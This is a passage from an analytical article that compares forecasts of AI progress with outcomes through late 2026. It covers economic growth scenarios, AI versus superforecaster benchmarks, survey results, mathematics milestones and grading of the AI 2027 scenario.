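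Bottlenecks can limit growth even where companies adopt AI. Suppose AI does a fifth of all work instantly, while people still need as long as before for the other four-fifths. The same workers can then produce at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much. That gain adds about 4.6 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread over five years, but only about 1.1 if it is spread over 20. Annual growth therefore depends on the speed of adoption as well as the final gain.

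Like LEAP's panelists, participants mentioned the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain from AI. Several noted that companies spend heavily on equipment and reorganising their work before AI pays off, so measured productivity may look poor at first. Some economists thought unrest, war or mass withdrawal from work could reduce growth if AI progressed rapidly.

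Those whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth mostly relied on the argument that AI would produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles. Many of the more cautious economists agreed that faster research was the most likely way for AI to change growth, but doubted that it would happen soon.

The participants also seem to have disagreed about whether AI would help workers or replace them. Those who expected very fast growth expected fewer adults to be in the labour force than the others did. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% to 2030 under rapid progress thought that 47% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, while other economists expected 58%. Among superforecasters the figures were 30% and 59%, though only ten of them expected such fast growth.

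### What the conditional forecasts cannot settle

No economy has yet had AI that outperforms people at most tasks, so participants had no close precedent for the rapid scenario. The survey showed past growth on a prominent graph beside each question, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have kept forecasts too close to history. Participants did recognise that the rapid scenario was harder to predict. Economists' typical range for growth in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of a result beyond each end, was 0.4% to 5.0% overall and 1.0% to 7.0% in the rapid scenario.

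Two people who read the same rapid-progress scenario may also picture different levels of AI, from one that barely qualifies as rapid progress to one far beyond it. The study would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

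That is reasonable for 2030 but less convincing for 2050. The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, so participants had to make their own assumptions about the next 20 years. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI capabilities in 2045. Some of the 39.7% in the table for the labour force in 2050 is probably disagreement about later capabilities, but the survey data don't show how much.

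The forecasts will also be hard to score. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so at most one of each person's three growth forecasts for 2030 will be tested. By the economists' average estimate, there is an 86% chance that the forecasts for rapid progress, which people disagree about most, will be impossible to score. Even if progress is rapid, growth will also depend on many other things, including wars and recessions. As with LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe, people may also have imagined scenarios that differ in more than AI.

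### How little 2026 can settle

One year's growth will be weak evidence of which forecasts are right, because the main questions cover five-year averages. If the economy grew by 4% in one of the five years and by 2.5% in the others, the average would be 2.8%, below the 3.3% that the median economist expected if AI progressed rapidly.

Strong growth can also come from building AI rather than using it. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if it never makes workers more productive. One year of fast growth would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of AI that participants were asked to imagine.

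Output per hour worked measures those effects more directly, but it is just as hard to judge from one year. Economists expected it to grow by an average of 2.0% a year to 2030 with slow AI progress and 3.2% with rapid progress. It rose by 0.9% between 2021 and 2022 and fell by 1.4% the next year, a swing almost twice the gap between the two forecasts.

The survey also asked about US growth and productivity between the last quarter of 2025 and the last quarter of 2026. Those forecasts can be scored in early 2027, when the figures come out. The scores will show who better predicted one year of the economy, but most of the economists' arguments about slow adoption are about the decades after that.

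## Forecasts of when AI would match the best forecasters

Most of the forecasts about the economy will take years to score. LEAP's fifth wave also asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters, and evidence on that question began to emerge within months. The superforecasters had a stake in the answer, since some sell forecasts for a living and all have a reputation to lose.

### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

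The question concerned ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses only questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are due, because a model may have seen the answers to older questions in its training data (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024).

Half of the questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half, called "dataset questions", from regularly updated statistics. One might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month.

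In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. Their median forecasts, which the institute calculated for each question, were clearly more accurate than those of the best language models, which did about as well as the public's median. The superforecasters have not taken part since, but AI systems have been given new questions every two weeks, so the institute adjusts for the difficulty of each question when it compares the two.

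On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market gives an event 70%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens, the market scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05 (lower is better). In an independent reanalysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that the superforecasters averaged 0.083 on the 57 market questions with known answers, compared with 0.100 for the market. An AI system matches them if it beats the market by the same 0.017 on its own set of questions.

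In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI, but only modestly, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They quoted Nate Silver's guess that AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's guess that it would take one or two.

### Superforecasters gave the earliest date

The median superforecaster in the fifth wave expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

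The superforecasters did not give the latest date, as would be expected if professional pride had shaped their answers. The groups also came in the same order when LEAP asked about eight-hour software tasks, where superforecasters' professional pride was not at stake. Pride evidently was not the main influence, though it may have had a small effect, and without it the superforecasters might have said 2027.

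Good Judgment objected to how the institute presented this result. The institute's short summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". According to Good Judgment, many of those who gave early dates also argued that an AI win would mean little. It quotes a passage from the full report, missing from the summary, in which the institute says many forecasters thought AI did well where data were plentiful but struggled with geopolitical judgment. The institute adds that others thought the benchmark favoured AI, because the human score dates from 2024 and AI systems get many attempts.

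Repeated attempts raise the chance that a slightly inferior system passes the mark by luck. If 20 such systems try independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The quoted passages partly support the objection. Expecting AI to beat a particular score soon is different from thinking highly of its judgment, and "bullish" does not distinguish between them. But Good Judgment does not dispute the medians, and the short summary included the debate over the milestone's significance. Superforecasters also disagreed about how low the bar was. One expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

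Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this question, as AI company leaders do in their own predictions, because it sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses. Clients may pay over $10,000 and wait a week for a forecast from superforecasters, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and answers in ten minutes.

### How AI caught up in 2026

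The first signs that AI had matched the best forecasters were unreliable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that three of them had fallen back by mid-April, as more questions resolved.

AI systems did better in the July results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the main leaderboard, which gives both kinds of question equal weight. Cassi's system, the best of them, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It was also the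 first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment replied that the institute was comparing new AI systems with people who had forecast two years earlier, largely alone and with little chance to update. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

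However, copying market prices alone can't explain Cassi's result. On ForecastBench's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculates that submitting the market price shown with each question would have scored about 71 in August 2026. The superforecasters, who had also seen market prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

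The comparison also has a bias in the humans' favour. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post objected that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid some of these problems. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten "Pros" answer the same questions as AI bots in the same period. The site selects Pros for their forecasting records and clear explanations. They can discuss the questions with each other, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that did best on other questions.

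For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), using the probabilities each team gave to the actual outcome. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column converts them into typical differences in probability.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against Pros | Bots' probability for the actual result, compared with Pros' |
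|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Good Judgment had cited the Pros' large leads in these tournaments in its July reply, but those leads had almost disappeared in the two 2026 results. The best individual forecasters were still human. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could surpass its Pros by mid-2027.

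AI also won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest for people and bots that ended in September. AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the tournaments against Pros. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, its questions cover only about four months, and its scoring rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer longest, which probably favors software that can update at any hour. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such successes "more like exhibition results". But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few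 top superforecasters were no longer confident they could beat the bots, though they had a reason to resist that conclusion.

### "Indistinguishable" does not mean equal

The institute's test for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the superforecasters 41% of the time. The result is therefore not good evidence that their accuracy differs. They may be equally accurate, or there may have been too few questions to detect a difference.

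By Dominus's figures for market questions, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, a difference of 0.0047. Combining the margins of error gives a 95% range for that difference from about 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour to 0.029 in Cassi's. The superforecasters could therefore be ahead of Cassi's system by more than their measured lead over the market, or Cassi's system could be well ahead of them.

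Showing that the two are equal for practical purposes would require a different test. Researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole range lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.005, they would need roughly 24 times as many questions, even if the measured difference were zero.

The summer gap in Metaculus scores was 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a margin of error of about six points either way, compared with under four in spring. The summer gap was closer to zero than the spring gap but measured less precisely, so it is not much better evidence of equality.

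The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its results would replace the two-year-old human score, though Good Judgment also wants the comparison to include teamwork and updating of forecasts.

### Questions that remain harder for AI

The evidence of parity comes mostly from short-range questions about single events. Many questions in LEAP and the economic study were conditional, such as what growth would be if AI progressed rapidly. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with institute staff in November 2026, reports that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions. Staff thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions and were preparing a better test.

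ForecastBench could not have settled this. In its original design, half of the questions for AI models were about pairs of events, but the organisers left these out of the human set because superforecasters' time is expensive. Forecasts about pairs imply how likely one event is if the other happens. For example, someone who gives a 30% chance to the first event and a 12% chance to both implies a 40% chance (12 ÷ 30) of the second if the first happens.

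Questions about causes are harder still. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of how the economy will do if that party wins does not show what effect its victory would have. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. AI forecasts covering many years cannot yet be tested because capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

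AI systems have also made the same errors as people in forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast among their underestimates. An AI system that matches superforecasters on elections and oil prices may therefore predict AI progress no better than they do.

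### AI systems as another group

Organisers of joint exercises can now include AI systems alongside experts, superforecasters and the public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports forecasts from three AI companies' systems alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. However, only six events had expert forecasts. One company's system also answered on 16 June, while the experts had until 27 July, so some of the differences between their forecasts may reflect six weeks of news.

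AI systems could be especially useful for testing how a question's wording affects the answers. Developers can wipe a system's memory between attempts, so it could answer each version without recalling its earlier answers. However, the results would apply to AI systems, which may not react to wording as people do.

A large number of AI forecasters would not provide as many independent opinions. In Metaculus's spring survey of outside bot makers, the ten most successful respondents all used versions of GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. AI also cannot yet substitute for people who disagree. Institute staff told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system asked to assume fast AI timelines raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

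The human groups may be changing too. Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats its system like another professional forecaster. These accounts do not show how many LEAP panelists do the same, but it would be surprising if none did. The practice may also become harder to avoid, since Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question in a 2027 public forecasting contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026).

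AI assistance could make individual forecasters more accurate but their combined forecast less accurate. Suppose 60 forecasters each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. By the formula for averages given earlier, the typical error of their combined forecast is 0.46s. If they all consult similar AI models and the correlation rises to 0.5, it becomes 0.71s. The AI would have to reduce each person's error by about 35% to keep the combined forecast as accurate as before.

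Shared AI advice would also reduce the measured disagreement between forecasters, even if none of them had persuaded another. If superforecasters used AI more than experts did, this could create a gap between the two groups' forecasts that had little to do with their own judgment. Organisers could check for both effects by asking panelists which AI tools they used for each forecast, or by asking a random half to answer before consulting any.

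## The forecasts against what happened by late 2026

Most of these forecasts extend to 2030 or later, but by December 2026 events had resolved or surpassed enough of them for a first check. The cleanest test is a survey that covered only 2025, because all its questions had the same resolution date.

### An open survey on 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter on AI, invited anyone interested to forecast the year's progress. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to analyse the 421 responses.

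The respondents volunteered, mostly after seeing the newsletter or AI Digest's posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. The respondents as a group were probably among the forecasters most bullish about AI progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

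Besides FrontierMath, the survey covered RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score), SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) and OSWorld (simple computer tasks). The starting scores include the results of o3, an OpenAI model that set new records as the survey was starting.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
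|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

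The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. But the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench and OSWorld. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error.

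Some respondents gave low figures for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that wins hacking contests might attract regulators. Others said the test looked hard but didn't work out what the existing trend implied.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy, and OpenAI sets the ratings itself, so respondents were partly forecasting a company's decisions. On weapons, many argued correctly that models would struggle to invent new threats.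 They overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with basic training.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Its $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the companies' total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

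Participants overestimated public concern about AI. Those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue within the year.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy did not support either long-run view over the other.

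In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited forecasts for a second survey. It covers test scores, revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion in 2026, so its final results will not be known until the end of the year.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's panelists expected less progress than AI Digest's respondents, even though they answered later. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. Most panelists forecast a lower score, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, as AI Digest's respondents had predicted about a year earlier.

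The table sets some of the groups' median forecasts beside the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
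| Work assisted by generative AI at the end of 2025 | Most panelists about 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On FrontierMath, AI passed the experts' median for 2030 more than four years early.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Todd report different outcomes for LiveCodeBench Pro. The institute gives 33%, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and treats it as a minimum because later results can only raise the record. Todd gives 53% for the end of the year. According to a comment on the institute's post, the hard set contained only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving eight of 15 would give 53%, so the two figures may differ by three problems. Todd is probably counting a different model or a different quarter's problems.

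With so few problems, neither score is precise. Five correct answers out of 15 are compatible with an underlying success rate between about 15% and 58%. According to the same comment, when LEAP asked the question, the best models had each solved one problem and together had solved three. The experts' forecast of 14% therefore amounted to one more problem in a year. The forecast was clearly too low, but the difference was only three problems, which is weaker evidence than "33% instead of 14%" suggests.

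The forecast for AI at work was too low because the organisers' starting figure of 2% was outdated. Panelists who said 4% for the end of 2025 were forecasting a doubling. If the later estimate of 4.1% was the right starting point, the rise to 5.7% was only about 40%. The panel would then have overestimated how fast the use of AI was growing and underestimated how much people already used it.

The time-horizon forecasts may end up with the smallest errors. In May, with seven months to go, the record was slightly above the public's median forecast for December and slightly below the medians of the professional forecasters and technology-company experts. Todd's own forecast of six hours seemed on track in October.

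A review made before the deadlines will also find more underestimates than overestimates, even if the forecasters were equally prone to both. A forecast for 2030 can turn out too low as soon as a new record is set, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this bias because their deadline has passed, and their errors were smaller and more mixed. Still, the bias can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath. If panelists had been as likely to expect too much as too little, a score of 94% in 2026 would not have surprised nearly all of them.

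### Mathematics

The groups' forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' survey gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 and about 20% by 2030. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey were more sceptical, and according to Todd, their median date for AI solving a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2054.

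In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Two months later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

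The researchers could have given an early success some chance and still had a median of 2054. If they thought the yearly chance was constant, a 50% chance within about 29 years implies roughly a 4% chance by September 2026. LEAP's experts came closer, since 10% by the end of 2027 suggests around 5% to 7% by that September, but what happened was unlikely by either estimate.

The scoring will not fully reflect this. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait means official recognition can't come before late 2028, so LEAP's question for 2027 will probably resolve "no". Todd calls his forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", yet on a "no" it would get a nearly perfect score of 0.005. In that case, someone who had foreseen the events of 2026 and answered 90% would score 0.81. Scores on the 2030 question should reflect foresight better. If that question resolves "yes", the median expert's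 20% will score 0.64 and superforecaster Dan Mayland's 40% will score 0.36.

Demis Hassabis had influenced Mayland by hinting at a solution within about a year and a half. That timing was about right, though OpenAI reached the solution first. Todd also names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

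Some forecasts were too early. The LessWrong forum writer jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, lists one from 2024 that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium problem in 2025. It missed by about nine months, whereas the surveyed researchers' median was 28 years late.

In the 2023 project on the roots of disagreement, the sceptics, who expected less danger from AI, thought a similar feat was twice as likely as the worried group did. The sceptics should therefore have been less surprised by AI's mathematical results, although neither group had thought success likely.

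### Who came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, though Todd thinks they did so only slightly. A reader who expected whatever leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

The experts' lead over the public is the best-supported part of Todd's ranking. It appears in the FrontierMath forecasts and in most of LEAP's other questions from 2025. Their lead over superforecasters is less clear. When the two groups disagreed in LEAP's first four waves, experts usually expected more progress, which turned out to be more accurate. But both groups gave about a 20% chance of a Millennium problem being solved with AI by 2030. In spring 2026, superforecasters gave a slightly higher forecast for time horizons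 and expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did, so Todd's ranking fits the 2025 forecasts better than those of 2026.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and fast progress makes that article look better. But he reports his own errors, including two forecasts that were far too low, and he thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

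The choice of questions is a more serious weakness. Todd did not draw them at random, and he did not calculate scores for each group. The outcomes of most of the questions are also correlated, because a better model raises test scores, time horizons and revenue together. If the errors on five questions have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for the XPT gives 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7, so the five carry about as much information as 1.7 independent questions. In a period of fast progress, the group that predicts the most progress will come first on nearly all of them, whether or not its members understand AI better.

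LEAP could produce a fairer ranking by scoring all its resolved questions with its own rules. When the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's fourth wave, it said it looked forward to identifying the most accurate panelists and seeing what they believed about other topics. Individual scores would also show whether the best forecasters came from one group or were spread across all of them.

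### The leaders' record

Todd's favourable view of company leaders is difficult to reconcile with lists of their failed predictions. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and judged only one correct. That one came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four failed:

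- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the job.
- Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

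All three predictions by company leaders were thus too optimistic. However, the ledger's editors choose the loudest predictions they can find, which are likely to be bolder than most. jessicata's larger collection has the same bias. Most of its predictions for 2025 overestimated AI, and jessicata points out that people who make striking claims about the next year tend to expect a lot from it.

Todd and the list-makers also measure different things. The list-makers check whether a prediction came true by its deadline, so an event that happens nine months late and one that never happens both count as failures. Todd measures how late the event was. By that standard, a leader whose forecasts are always a few months too early is far more useful than an expert whose forecasts are always several years too late. But the standard works only when it is clear that the event happened, and leaders seldom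 describe events that precisely. jessicata marked Amodei's prediction about code as false "in the relevant sense", ruling out a count of lines. One commenter replied that lines of code were a natural reading of "90 percent of the code". Another reading raised in the same discussion was 90% of economically useful code.

Anthropic's official prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 has the same problem, and its deadline is now close. Redwood Research credits the company for making a prediction but wishes it had been more precise and had said what should happen along the way. A commenter on jessicata's list argued that the company's standard of matching a Nobel Prize winner's abilities covers only tasks such a person could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks, while discoveries that win Nobel Prizes take years. An AI model could do those shorter tasks well before it could make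 such a discovery.

Nobody has scored leaders and panelists on the same questions. No leader gave a figure for FrontierMath in LEAP, and the panelists did not forecast how much code AI would write by September 2025. Todd was therefore judging the leaders' general direction when he ranked them first, and his ranking is little evidence for or against their boldest claims. If his rule of thumb held over longer periods, Amodei's January 2025 forecast of broadly superhuman AI in about two years would imply a date between 2027 and 2031. That is still about 20 years before the median expert's date for AGI, but a rule based on predictions for the next few months may not work for longer ones.

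### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, is a detailed scenario, so it is easier to check than a remark in an interview. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then builds superintelligence during 2027. Todd notes that Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant the scenario as the most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later.

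In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace of measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario puts a result ten months after publication and it takes 20, the pace is 50%. The scenario's events of 2027 run from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, they would begin after 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, in mid-2029.

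The authors got 65% by first averaging within categories such as computing power and test scores. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the authors thought was too many. One of the slowest results was on SWE-bench Verified. The AI Futures Project had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was still 80.9% at the end of the year.

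The newsletter Second Thoughts published an objection that the 65% mostly reflects test scores and data centres. Progress on "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and the rest of the scenario depends on uplift. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue, another measure of real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Todd's figures are consistent with this. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

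In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the rise may come from a change of method, since they dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores. They said their biggest error was predicting that public attention to AI would increase. A survey showed no increase, although they suspected that it was a poor measure. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects and leading companies to improve their security by then, and saw little sign of either.

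Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. If METR is right, these forecasters, who are best known for expecting fast progress, also expected too little. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

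Outsiders can't easily check whether it is. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it thought the evidence would be useful to competitors. A sceptic of rapid takeoff complained that too much was missing. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried about such a takeoff, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

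In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the scenario was much too optimistic about real work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published data on how their staff use AI. Naam calculates from these data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, and the original scenario's figures are more than 100 times as long. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

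The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests, and METR already expected specialists to finish many of its test tasks up to ten times faster than its stated times. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research thought time horizons on AI companies' ordinary internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly. Naam thinks it is growing. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, so it would matter much less if the real-world figure were doubling every few months. By Naam's account, OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly than that between June and October.

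The authors' timelines have lengthened and then shortened. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, all the authors thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Forecasters should revise their views when evidence arrives, but revisions this large also show how much the dates depend on the latest result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the last change and puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

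### Why the forecasts ran slow

Todd blames his own errors partly on adding percentage points where he should have multiplied. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two points would expect a score of 10% to reach only 12% in the same time.

Even LEAP's more optimistic experts often reasoned in terms of percentage-point gains. They cited a rise on FrontierMath of about five points every couple of months. Starting from 40% at the end of 2025, that rate would give about 62% in September 2026, when the actual score was 94%.

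But thinking in multiples would not always have helped. A score can't keep doubling as it approaches 100%, so it is better to multiply the odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems not solved. Suppose that at the end of 2025 someone expected the next year's progress to match the last year's. The table shows the score each method gives for the end of 2026, depending on whether the last year's progress is measured from before or after o3.

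| FrontierMath score taken as the start of 2025 | Adding the same points again | Multiplying the odds again |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 78% | 96% |
| 24%, after o3 | 56% | 58% |

The starting point makes more difference than the method. A forecaster who treated o3 as a one-time leap and measured progress from there would have forecast far too little progress with either method. Treating o3 as part of the trend and multiplying would have produced a forecast close to the actual result.

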